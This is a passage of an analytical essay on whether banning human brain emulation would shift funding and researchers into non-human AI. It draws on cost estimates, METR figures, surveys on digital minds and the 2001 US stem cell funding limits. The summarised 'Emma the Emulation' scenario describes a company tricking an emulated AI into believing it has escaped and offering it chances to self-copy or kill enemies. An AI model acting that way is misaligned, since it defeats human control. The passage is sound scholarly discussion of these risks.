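The new estimate of $100 million for a mouse brain works out at about $1.40 for each of its 70 million neurons. Wellcome's proofreading figure works out at $100–300 a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the full cost in recent zebrafish projects at about $100 a neuron, down from $16,500 for the first worm, so costs would have to fall roughly 70-fold again to meet the new estimate. A mouse brain is about half a cubic centimetre and would take some 850 years to process at PATHFINDER's quoted speed. Finishing in five years would mean running about 170 copies continuously, which is feasible for software, but less so if people have to check much of the output.

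The techniques exist, but nobody has combined them on a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe E11 Bio's method as unproven at scale. They expect a comprehensive mouse programme, which would need more than a wiring map, to cost between $100 million and about $1 billion. The McGovern Institute estimates that the mouse wiring map will take 10 to 15 years. The five-year figure is best read as how long a well-funded project would take if everything worked.

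A human brain has more than 1,000 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Even at $1.40 per neuron, mapping its wiring would cost over $120 billion, and probably more, since human neurons tend to be larger. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about as much as images of 2,000 mouse brains. That much data would also make the project hard to hide. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine facilities the size of semiconductor factories, with thousands of microscopes running in parallel.

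Zanichelli and colleagues treat imaging a dead brain as a problem of engineering and money, because the tissue can be stored for as long as the imaging takes. A living brain is harder to record because light scatters in the tissue, so microscopes can follow individual cells in a mouse only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes go deeper but sample few cells, and surgeons can't fill a healthy person's brain with them. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore describe recordings of every neuron across a whole human brain as "permanently out of reach".

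Emulation could still be possible without such recordings. In worms, fish and flies, researchers might record nearly every neuron, map the same animal's wiring and molecules, and learn to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure. They could then apply the same rules to a scanned human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this strategy, but nobody yet knows whether rules learned from these animals would hold for people. There would also be no complete recording of the person's brain activity to check the emulation against.

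### Non-human AI in 2026

Non-human AI is much nearer to general intelligence than emulation is, and it is improving fast. METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. Its January 2026 table lists about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it can't measure reliably beyond that with its current tasks. A correction in March lowered the scores of recent models by up to 20%, which hardly changes the trend.

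The tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success, so a long time horizon doesn't mean a model can do most intellectual work. Evidence from inside the companies is more direct but less independent. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

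In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the RAND research institute, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) name two developments that would force forecasters with long timelines to reconsider. One is an AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and the other is the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Neither METR's nor Anthropic's figures show that either has happened, though both sets of figures have risen quickly.

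Forecasts of AGI still vary widely. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on growth in computing power centre on the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey. It asked when machines would outperform people at every task, a stricter standard than AGI as defined here, and it predates nearly all the progress that METR has measured. The researchers' median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116.

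There are fewer forecasts for emulation, and they tend to be vague. The Asimov Press essay, whose author had just spent a year studying the subject, says a human brain is likely to run on a computer "in the next few decades". Even this optimistic estimate, from someone who wants the field to grow, is later than most AGI forecasts.

### Which kind of digital mind comes first

Caviola and Saad (2025) compare the two routes in *Futures with Digital Minds*, using a survey of 67 people from February and March 2025. Respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to count only those whose lives could go about as well or as badly as a human's.

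The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median chance of one being created was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad then asked which kinds of system could have experiences and which kind would have them first.

| Kind of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
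|---|---|---|
| Machine learning system | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 85% | 10% |
| Nobody ever creates a digital mind | – | 20% |

All the figures are medians, so the last column doesn't add up to 100%. Participants thought a simulated brain was the most likely of these systems to be capable of consciousness, but considered machine learning more than three times as likely to produce the first system capable of it. In their comments, they mentioned the money going into machine learning and the record of large brain simulation projects, such as Europe's Human Brain Project, which some felt had failed to meet its goals.

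The 15% is probably too high an estimate of the chance that emulation arrives before AGI, because the question was about consciousness, and a machine learning system could do most intellectual work without being conscious. If that happened, a brain simulation built decades later would still count as the first digital mind. Most participants expected AGI to come first, and the median estimate of the chance that any kind of digital mind would arrive before AGI was 27.5%.

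Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Answers varied with background. The median AI specialist gave a 50% chance of digital minds by 2040, while the median professional forecaster gave 15%, though only seven forecasters took part. These differences affect the predicted dates more than the predicted order. Someone who doubts that machine learning can produce consciousness has a reason to think the first digital mind is more likely to be a brain simulation, but that doubt is no reason to expect AGI later.

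Caviola and Saad also asked about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, a shorter version of the one Metzinger wants. Respondents were divided but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters thought it would give people time to prepare, while some opponents worried that delay would mean the first digital minds arrived when the stakes were higher.

If non-human AI is this far ahead, a ban on emulation is very unlikely to change which comes first. It could still affect how soon non-human AI arrives and whether emulation follows.

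### Whether AI will speed up emulation

Some survey participants thought AI could make emulation arrive sooner, and to some extent it has already sped up the work. Software that traces neurons made the fly maps possible, PATHFINDER accounts for part of the fall in the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain, and AI-based compression can shrink the image files by a factor of up to 128. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, is building AI agents to help complete wiring diagrams.

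More capable AI might also help with the harder problem of predicting what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. Machine learning is good at finding such patterns when it has enough examples, but the field lacks them. Producing them requires recording neural activity in a living animal, preserving its brain, imaging it and staining it for dozens of proteins, and a better model wouldn't remove the need for those steps. AI could help people design faster microscopes or choose more informative experiments, but laboratories would still need time to build the equipment and run it. A superintelligent system might find a way round these limits that nobody has thought of, so any forecast of emulation after AGI is very uncertain.

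The more emulation depends on advanced AI, the less likely it is to arrive before AGI. Help from AI would shorten the gap between the two without reversing their order. A ban on running human emulations would stop nobody today, because nobody can build one yet. But if AGI arrived and cut the remaining decades of work to a few years, the ban would prevent people from running emulations they could build.

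## Where money, researchers and demand would go after a ban

The second premise of the argument against a ban is that the displaced effort would move to non-human AI. That effort consists of money, researchers and demand, which might not all go to the same place. The premise is most plausible if the ban is broad, so this section assumes a ban that stops scanning and model-building as well as the running of human emulations.

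### How much money could move

There seems to be no published total for emulation research alone. The closest figures cover all basic neuroscience. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts worldwide funding at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives a total of about $8 billion over the past ten years, excluding medical research on the brain. Both figures can be right only if spending averaged about $0.2 billion a year in the earlier decade.

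Emulation gets a small part of this. Fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Schons budgets $150,000 a year for each employee of a brain-mapping project, and at that rate their pay would total less than $75 million a year. The companies are small too. Eon Systems, which built the virtual fly, raised $3.5 million in its seed round, according to Untapped Ventures, one of its investors.

Suppose emulation received $1 billion a year, more than either estimate for all of basic neuroscience, and a ban sent all of it to AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The extra $1 billion would add about 0.14%, or about 12 hours of the four companies' spending, and the more realistic $75 million would add less than an hour.

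These sums are not directly comparable. Capital spending goes on buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years, and companies use much of it to serve customers rather than to develop new models. Research money mostly pays for people and experiments. A billion dollars of research that produced a better training method could advance AI far more than the same amount spent on extra data centres.

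Comparing research budgets is fairer and makes emulation look less negligible. Schons notes that Apple spent 25 times as much on research and development as the world spent on basic neuroscience over a similar period. Apple's spending works out at about $20 billion a year, so the imaginary $1 billion would be 5% of one company's research budget. It would be a much smaller share of the whole industry's spending on AI research, but probably more than 0.14%.

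Much of the money could not move to AI. Governments are the main funders of neuroscience laboratories, as López Lloreda reports in *Which sources fund your neuroscience research?* (2025). An agency with a neuroscience budget would most likely give the money to other neuroscientists.

Private investors have more freedom, and those who like brain technology can already invest in brain implants and related devices instead. They have put more than $2 billion into the six major American brain implant companies in recent years, according to Bloomberg's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million for Eye Implant* (2026). Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded to connect brains to computers, raised $252 million in a single round, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion,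 including commitments, across 31 companies that make implants or related devices, which is more than a thousand times Eon's seed round.

Investors have funded a few companies that combine neuroscience with AI. Two neurosurgeons raised $25 million for The Biological Computing Co., which uses living neurons to develop an alternative to silicon chips and to the design behind today's large models (Fortune, 2026). Investment in that company would support brain-inspired AI. Hemispheric raised $52 million for an AI model that reads brain signals from outside the skull (Dina, 2026), but getting better at reading those signals would not obviously bring AGI closer.

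Where donors' money would go also depends on their motives. According to the Asimov Press essay, its writer first studied emulation to reduce the risks from advanced AI, but has become less hopeful that it will help because AI is moving so quickly. A donor with the same motive would be unlikely to respond to a ban by paying to make AI more capable, and would more naturally fund AI safety research.

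### Which researchers AI companies would want

Emulation needs people to record living brains, image dead ones and build models. Schons describes these as separate crafts, and laboratories tend to specialise in one. The table lists the stages of the work, and its last two columns are inferences from the skills each stage needs.

| Work in emulation | Value to an AI company | Other likely employers |
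|---|---|---|
| Recording neurons in living animals | Low | Brain implant companies, drug research, basic neuroscience |
| Fixing, staining and imaging brain tissue | Low | Pathology, biotechnology, microscope makers |
| Writing software that traces neurons in images | High | Medical imaging |
| Fitting and running large models of neurons | High | Drug research, companies that decode brain signals |
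| Designing chips for brain simulation | High | Chip makers, robotics |

The modellers could move to AI most easily. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how modellers have largely switched from specialised supercomputers to graphics processors, which AI companies also use. Their newer software supports automatic differentiation, the standard method in AI for calculating how to adjust a model's parameters. At the scale of a mammal's brain, their main hardware problems are memory and the speed of the links between chips, and engineers who train large AI models struggle with both.

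Some chip designers have already moved from brain research to AI without a ban. Engineers in Dresden developed the SpiNNaker2 chip as part of Europe's Human Brain Project. SpiNNcloud Systems, a company founded in 2021, now sells the technology for energy-efficient AI. In June 2025 it won €10 million from the European Innovation Council in a generative AI competition, according to EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action*.

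This example supports the premise by showing that some skills transfer. But if AI can already attract people out of brain simulation, many of those who wanted to leave have left, and the rest have presumably stayed because they care about brains, medicine or uploading. A ban would therefore displace the people least inclined to work on AI. Some of them would still take AI jobs if they lost their own, and young programmers would probably do so more often than senior biologists.

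Few researchers would move to AI in any case. The MICrONS consortium, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, lists about 100 names. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors after more than a decade. If half of the 500 people in emulation had computational skills and half of those joined AI companies, AI would gain 125 people. They might include someone with an important idea, but the effect on AI would usually be minor. Emulation would suffer much more. Zanichelli and colleagues think each person's arrival or departure can change the course of such a small field.

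A ban that covered all 5,000 people in overlapping fields would displace more people, but most of them work on problems that would exist without emulation, and they would try to keep doing neuroscience. American neuroscientists have a more immediate reason to look for other work, since López Lloreda reports that the federal government has cancelled grants and awarded fewer new ones.

Some brain modellers who lost their jobs because of a ban could move to related projects without changing fields. Stanford scientists want to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they plan to collect over five years, though others question whether it would be feasible or useful, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A trained model that predicts brain activity without copying one person's wiring might fall outside a ban on emulation.

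### Buyers of work and people who want to survive

Nobody can buy a human emulation yet, so demand here means what people hope to buy later.

Employers who would hire an emulated engineer mainly want the engineering, so they would accept non-human AI that could do the work at a similar price and quality. Nearly all of this demand would go to non-human AI after a ban, but most of it has gone there already. Companies that want machines to write software now pay for large models, and a ban on emulation would not give them a new reason to do so. The exceptions are jobs in which the customer wants a human mind, or a particular one. A publisher might want more novels from a dead author, and a family firm might want its founder's judgement.

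People who hope to survive death cannot get what they want from a large model. A model trained on someone's diary would only imitate the writer. Better training would not fix this because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

A widow who misses her husband's way of talking might still find comfort in the diary model, so AI could replace part of what an emulation would offer her. It would do nothing for someone who wants to go on living, as her husband did. If uploading were banned, such a person could put money into medical research on ageing, have their brain preserved in case the law changed, or look for a country that allowed the procedure. None of these choices would speed up AI much.

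Researchers are also potential customers, since they could test treatments on emulated brains before trying them on patients. Schons compares this to aircraft design, where simulations save time without replacing wind tunnels. After a ban, drug companies would probably use more laboratory animals, cultured tissue and simpler computer models. Some of those models would use machine learning, but they would be built to predict how a brain responds to a drug, a far narrower goal than general intelligence.

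So most of the demand that could move to AI has already done so, and people who want something only uploading could provide would have little reason to turn to AI. This is a serious problem for the second premise. Those who want uploading in order to survive would also have a strong motive to evade a ban, since no legal product would satisfy them.

### American stem cell research after 2001

The United States has restricted a young and controversial field before. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he would limit federal funding in the field to research on cell lines that already existed. The policy placed no limit on private, state or local money, so it was much milder than a ban.

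*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured how research changed after the policy by counting the later papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, on the assumption that scientists cite the discoveries they build on. It compared citations from American and foreign scientists before and after the policy. To allow for other changes in world science, it made the same comparison for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 and that the policy did not affect.

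The method is called difference-in-differences. Let U be the number of citations from American scientists and F the number from foreign ones. Simplified, the effect of the policy is

effect = (change in U/F for stem cells) ÷ (change in U/F for RNA interference),

where each change is the ratio after the policy divided by the ratio before it. If U/F halved for stem cells and stayed the same for RNA interference, the effect would be 0.5, a fall of 50%. The full model also adjusts for the calendar year, the age of each paper and how often scientists tended to cite it.

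By this measure, American output was down 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002–2003, with the largest drop, 60%, in 2003. The shortfall averaged 29% in 2004–2007 and was no longer statistically significant by 2007. These losses are relative to the rest of the world, so the number of American papers did not necessarily fall by the same percentages. If the policy encouraged research abroad, that would also make the American figures look worse.

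A policy announced in August could hardly have halved that year's publications. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged scientists before anyone knew the rules. A serious proposal to ban emulation could likewise drive people away before it became law.

Well-funded universities coped best. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33% on average and then almost fully recovered, while output elsewhere fell by about 46% and only partly recovered. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, which suggests that some scientists got round the restriction by working with people in countries with looser rules.

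Other scientists cut back on this research. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his effort in the field. Anyone who wanted to use unapproved cells had to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* presents the opposite view, that the policy increased total funding by prompting states, companies and charities to act. Private donors did respond, but state money can't explain the start of the recovery, because New Jersey, the first state to pay out research grants, did so only in December 2005.

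The study provides less evidence about which other fields scientists joined. Furman and colleagues chose RNA interference as the main comparison because stem cell scientists could not easily switch to it. They rejected adult and animal stem cell research as a comparison because many laboratories already used several kinds of cell, so a scientist who lost funding for human embryonic cells could switch to mouse cells.

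If many scientists had made that switch, American work on the other stem cells should have grown, and embryonic research should have fallen further behind it than behind RNA interference. Instead, the gap was smaller and was clear only in 2002 and 2003. This is weak evidence against a large-scale switch, because the two fields shared laboratories and could have declined together. Furman and colleagues also warn that their method is poor at detecting moves into entirely new fields.

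The case gives only limited support to the second premise. For scientists who switched fields, the easiest move was to closely related work, which for most emulation researchers would be brain mapping or medical neuroscience. Many others stayed in their field and found a new funder or a foreign partner. That fits the fourth premise, that some research would continue despite a ban, better than the second. However, a real ban would remove the private funding that Harvard relied on, so it would probably push more people out of the field than the 2001 policy did.

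### Banning AI and leaving emulation legal

Substitution could also happen in the other direction. If governments banned advanced AI but not emulation, companies that wanted cheap intellectual labour might turn to copied brains. Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine such a world in their scenario "Emma the Emulation", in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*.

In the late 2030s, AI causes a series of disasters. Cyberattacks cripple infrastructure, drone wars kill large numbers of civilians, and automation brings economic turmoil. Governments unite to ban any system more advanced than GPT-7, the leading model of 2030. People keep using and refining models of that size, which become essential to the economy but never reach AGI. Humans still do the most important scientific research and hold the leading positions in politics and business.

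By 2080, decades of progress in brain imaging, modelling and automated research have made emulation the most promising route to AGI. The regulations allow it because emulation research involves no model classed as more advanced than GPT-7. The leading developer, OpenMind, has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. Its staff hope that emulations will end wage labour and help people live much longer. A few also hope for a digital afterlife, but uploading a particular person turns out to require another major advance.

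OpenMind builds Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers, starting with averages of their brains. At first she barely functions. After the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error, she can think coherently, and the company starts testing whether she is safe. It tricks her into believing she has escaped, offers her chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, and erases her memory and adjusts her brain when she chooses badly. The company then puts copies of her through about 10 billion subjective years of further tests. When it releases her, it has a huge backlog of orders, and it prepares special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

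Bradley and Saad wrote the scenario to show how people might mistreat a conscious AI while trying to make it safe, not to predict the effects of a ban, so it isn't evidence that substitution would happen. But it helps show what substitution would require. In the story, the ban on AI holds for some 40 years, and the permitted AI can help with brain research but can't do the work that buyers want from Emma. She can therefore satisfy a demand that the ban left unmet, whereas a ban on emulation today would leave almost no unmet demand that AI could satisfy.

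Emma is also not an upload. She combines thousands of brains and does not continue anyone's life, so she is closer to a generic brain model than to an emulated person. She provides the labour that customers in the scenario want, but not the afterlife that some employees wanted. A ban on AI could therefore lead to heavy investment in brain-based machines without producing anything that supporters of mind uploading would consider a success.

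Some people who want to stop AI development now would welcome a version of this substitution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, have argued that people with present-day abilities should not try to make superhuman AI safe. They would rather enhance human minds first, possibly through uploading, and leave the problem to the enhanced people.

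Supporters of this plan disagree in online discussions about when to start. Some argue for waiting, because AI may arrive long before uploading could help, so all available time should go into securing a pause. AI systems from just before the pause might then speed up brain research, as GPT-7 does in the scenario. Others reply that a pause may be short or fragile, and that if nobody trains emulation researchers until it begins, much of it will be over before they can achieve anything. That argument doesn't hold if the pause has no end date, because there would then be time to build the field from nothing.

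Critics object that uploading is many decades away while dangerous AI may be only a few years away, and some doubt that enhanced uploads would be safe in any case. The timing objection is strong if AI development continues, but much weaker if a pause holds. Governments would have to maintain an international agreement for decades, which is a lot to assume. A five-year pause would hardly help, since even by optimistic estimates, mapping one mouse brain would take about five years.

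### When substitution would be large

The two bans would have such different effects because they would increase spending on the permitted technology by different proportions. That spending grows by a fraction sD/P, where D is yearly spending on the banned technology, s is the share of it that moves to the permitted one, and P is current yearly spending on the permitted one.

At a generous estimate, $1 billion a year is spent on emulation, compared with $725 billion on AI. If a ban on emulation moved all of that $1 billion to AI, AI spending would rise by only 0.14%. If a ban on AI moved just 1% of AI spending to emulation, emulation would gain $7.25 billion a year, more than seven times its current budget. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that emulating an insect-sized brain would cost a few hundred million dollars and that a project to emulate a human brain would cost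 at least $10 billion.

The second calculation is only an illustration. Companies would keep many of their data centres to run the AI that remained legal, and even with extra money, researchers would still have to gather biological data step by step. But a larger effort could build on existing programmes. Bradley and Saad point out that Australia, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States have all supported large brain projects.

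A ban on emulation would push a lot of effort into AI only if emulation had first become an industry of comparable size. That could happen if emulated workers were close to going on sale and could do valuable work that non-human AI still did badly. Investors would then lose a large market to the ban, and non-human AI would be the obvious way to recover it. There is hardly any emulation industry to displace today, although the AI field that Hanson's 1994 scenario lacked now exists.

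Even a few dozen neuroscientists moving into AI could matter if AI progress stalled for lack of an idea they had. The spending figures don't rule this out. But the effect of a ban would then depend on a few people and one missing idea, which is much harder to predict than a general movement of money and staff.

A ban on AI would push a lot of effort into emulation only if it lasted for decades and covered brain-inspired AI as well as large models. If brain-inspired AI stayed legal, it would be an easier alternative than emulation. The law would also have to treat emulations as something other than advanced AI, even when they performed just as well. And it could not cap computing power, because that would restrict emulation too. Even the Fudan group's simplified brain simulation needed about 14,000 graphics processors.

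## How emulation research feeds brain-inspired AI

A ban on emulation would move little money and few people into AI, and it would also cut off the spillover from emulation research. If that spillover helps AI more than the added money and people would, a ban would slow non-human AI.

Supporters of emulation often count spillover into AI as a benefit. The Asimov Press essay describes emulations as a tool for studying computational solutions found in nature, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". The organisers of Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop*, which covered brain implants, emulation and AGI, hoped among other things for insights into building "more human-like AGI". People who fear AGI see that prospect as a reason not to do the research.

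### Inputs that both routes share

A ban would hardly affect computing hardware, one of the three inputs that Salamon and Shulman identified. Salamon already thought hardware was hard to influence, and AI companies now spend so much on chips that emulation laboratories' demand makes no difference.

Brain imaging is more vulnerable to a ban. Few people outside emulation and brain mapping need a map of every synapse in a whole brain, so a ban could remove much of the reason to build faster microscopes and tracing software. But a wiring map alone is of little use to an AI developer, for the same reasons that it is not an emulation.

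Salamon considered computational neuroscience the most likely bottleneck for emulation, and the input that extra funding could most easily increase. It probably also has the most to offer AI, because it deals with what brain circuits compute. Funding it, the most obvious way to speed up emulation, may therefore also produce the most spillover into AI. Salamon did not claim to know which route a push would help more, and said the most uncertain part of her argument was whether emulation could be made to come first.

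Much of this neuroscience would continue without any emulation project. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* (2024) summarises a workshop at which American neuroscientists and AI researchers discussed neuromorphic computing, "virtual brains" and models that combine the two fields. Their stated interest was brain science and health, neither of which requires copying a person. A ban on uploading would not stop that work or whatever AI gains from it.

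### What the 2011 workshop concluded

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit. Participants estimated an 85% chance that neuromorphic AI would arrive before emulation. They reasoned that people building an emulation would need to understand what the brain's components do and have the technology to reproduce them. They also expected a brain to be much harder to reverse-engineer than Microsoft Windows, which is already difficult.

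The workshop's participants leaned very narrowly towards the view that accelerating emulation would increase the risk from AI. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, includes their deciding reason, which was timing. They thought that work on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and that an earlier arrival made a good outcome less likely. They put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if ground-up AI came first. The report acknowledged "many shortcomings" in how the organisers had collected these opinions, so the narrow lean is weak evidence.

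In the 2009 poll that Salamon reported, people favoured emulation, but they were judging it as a way of reaching AGI. The 2011 group judged whether to push research that might produce something else first. Someone could consistently favour emulation and oppose the push, so the apparent reversal need not reflect a change of opinion.

One commenter in the online discussion doubted that simulated neurons would lead quickly to brain-inspired AI. He thought that knowing how to simulate a neuron might leave a designer about as far from intelligence as knowing how to make a transistor would. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence, that existing brains show how to connect them, and that people could simulate the simpler parts of a brain before the whole. The first commenter's doubt gained some support later, when the Fudan group simulated as many neurons as a human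 brain contains without producing a general intelligence.

A third commenter asked whether the argument about time also meant that nobody should accelerate ground-up AI, and someone on the Institute's side said it did. The workshop's reasoning therefore does not support restricting emulation while AI companies continue as before.

Both routes compared in the 85% forecast are now behind large models. If a large model becomes the first AGI, spillover matters only as far as brain research can speed up a field that is already moving fast without it.

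### Eth's ranking of the three routes

Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the brain-inspired AI produced by this spillover would be especially dangerous. As Eth reports the argument, such AI is messier than AI built from the ground up, so its builders would find it harder to give it the values they want. It would also lack the compassion and other human values that an emulated person might have. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to promote ground-up AI even if emulation is safer, because a push for emulation could produce brain-inspired AI instead.

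Eth accepts that brain-inspired AI is the least safe route but puts emulation above ground-up AI.

| Route | How orderly the system is | Human values built in | Eth's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-up AI | Most orderly, so easiest to align with chosen values | None | Middle |
| Brain-inspired AI | Messy | Not automatically | Least safe |
| Emulation | Perhaps messier still | Those of the person scanned | Safest |

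He draws this as a J-shaped curve. Let x be how closely a system resembles a human brain. Its expected safety is then roughly

S(x) = S₀ − m(x) + h(x),

where S₀ is the safety of ground-up AI, m(x) is what the system loses by being messy and h(x) is what it gains from inherited human values. The loss grows steadily with resemblance. The gain stays near zero until the resemblance is very close, and then rises steeply. Safety therefore falls before it recovers, and a project that stops partway along the curve leaves people worse off than if they had never moved towards the brain at all.

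Eth's curve illustrates an opinion and isn't based on data. Its right-hand end depends on whether finished emulations would be safe, which is a separate dispute. The left-hand end is less convincing now because the makers of today's large models understand only part of what a trained system does inside. These models therefore lack some of the orderliness that led Bostrom to rank ground-up AI above brain-inspired AI. If the difference between those two routes is now small, spillover is harmful mainly because it could bring AGI sooner, and less because it could bring a worse kind.

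Eth hopes that nanoscale probes would help emulation more than they would help brain-inspired AI. But he also expects the probes to reveal how neural circuits are arranged and what they do, which a designer of brain-inspired AI would want to know. His proposal depends on how much more the probes would help emulation, which nobody has measured.

### From partial emulations to AI products

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the 2026 forum post that made the claim about solving 5% to 95% of the problem, explains in detail how spillover might happen. Its author objects to what researchers would have to produce on the way to a finished emulation, but not to the emulation itself. He thinks one or a few emulated people might be able to end the danger from AGI, and that this would probably justify the risk of creating them.

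The argument begins with the uneven progress of brain research. Some brain cells lie near the surface, where microscopes can reach them, and others lie deep. Some processes take milliseconds, while others, such as changes in which genes a cell uses, take hours or days. Researchers will learn to reproduce the accessible parts long before the rest. The author can imagine an exception, a scanner that produces no brain data for the first 95% of its development and then produces all of it, but considers this very unlikely.

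Emulation research would first produce partial emulations, which could be valuable on their own. A partial emulation need not talk or learn; an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count. The author is just as concerned about the tools and knowledge for making one. He reasons that any project close to emulating a mind must already have produced powerful partial results.

AI developers would then put the results to use, since they have the computers and their job is to find applications for new components of intelligence. A piece of simulated cortex might be worth copying and training even if it is no help to someone hoping to survive death. The author thinks the same thing happened in AI safety, where researchers who wanted to make AGI safe shared ideas that made AI more capable. This is mostly his reading of the field's history, and it will be less persuasive to someone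 who thinks AI would have advanced just as quickly without those researchers.

The last part of the argument is that, because nobody can measure everything in a human brain, people building emulations will be tempted to use machine learning to train the missing parts until the whole system works. The author suspects that deriving rules from small animals and applying them to people would involve some of this, although Zanichelli and colleagues seem to prefer inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Training a system to be useful is much easier than training it to work internally as a human does. The result might behave like the person for 30 seconds and then, over hours, become steadily less human as its artificial learning rules changed it. Its builders would have found a way to use brain data to make more capable non-human AI, and would have shown everyone else that it can be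 done.

In the author's view, such a project is worthwhile only if the benefit of a true emulation, multiplied by the chance of achieving one, is greater than the harm from the partial results released along the way. That harm occurs whether or not the project succeeds. At a 5% chance of success, an illustrative figure, the benefit would have to be more than 20 times the harm. The author thinks the benefit is very large but the chance of success is small. He also says that he is not close to being an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

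He lists several conditions under which his conclusion might fail:

- Emulation might turn out to be fairly easy, with a direct path that skips the dangerous intermediate stages.
- An emulation that copied only the brain's electrical activity, with no ability to learn, might be both easy to make and useful. He doubts this, because a mind that stays accurate for a minute would be about as useful as a large model, and people already have those.
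- Some research, especially brain mapping that makes no attempt to work out how the brain learns, might be beneficial overall.
- Partial emulations might be harder for AI developers to exploit than he expects.
- Another group might already have discovered the brain's most dangerous algorithms without yet having built a dangerous AI from them. An emulation project would then have little left to leak, and racing to finish it could make sense.

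### Copying a brain without understanding it

Emulation was supposed to work without a theory of intelligence, which suggests that research on it might not reveal one either. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a Carboncopies workshop that Randal Koene, the organisation's founder, opened by warning that emulation research might reveal the crucial insight that superhuman AI had been missing. Koene discussed this with Anders Sandberg, and they concluded that it would not necessarily do so. According to Wiley, emulation researchers need to know how individual neurons work and how to reproduce them, but they don't need to work out the algorithms that the neurons carry out together.

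The forum post considers an extreme version of this approach, in which a project scans everything, avoids extracting any general principles, and closes without sharing its findings if the copy fails to run. The author doesn't believe that a real project could succeed this way, because its staff would need to test small emulations and build partial models as they went. Anyone who learned to copy a whole brain would also have learned to copy a piece of cortex. He also doubts that one large, secret project could keep its discoveries from leaking for as long as emulation would take.

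Limited computing power is another difficulty. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AGI might work, writes in a reply to the post that simulating a chip's individual transistors is so slow that the fastest computer available could not run the 1972 game *Pong* in real time that way. An emulation that copied every low-level detail of a brain would face a similar problem, so its builders would have to learn which details they could omit. That requires some understanding of what the circuit does.

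Koene and Sandberg are therefore most likely to be right about the early stages of emulation, when people are mainly preserving, imaging and tracing tissue. As a project gets closer to a working mind, its staff have to learn more about how the mind works. Emulation is still in its early stages, so a ban today would remove less spillover into AI than one imposed shortly before success.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, worried at the same workshop about emulations that were very capable but not quite human. He asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage. A company that wanted that advantage would then have a reason not to make a faithful copy.

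Others doubt that brains have much to offer AI developers. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told the workshop that emulation is a terrible way to develop AI that improves itself, and that engineering it would be better. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely to ever compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, even after people distil them into more efficient forms. These arguments do not rule out spillover, because an inefficient brain could still contain one mechanism that would improve a large model.

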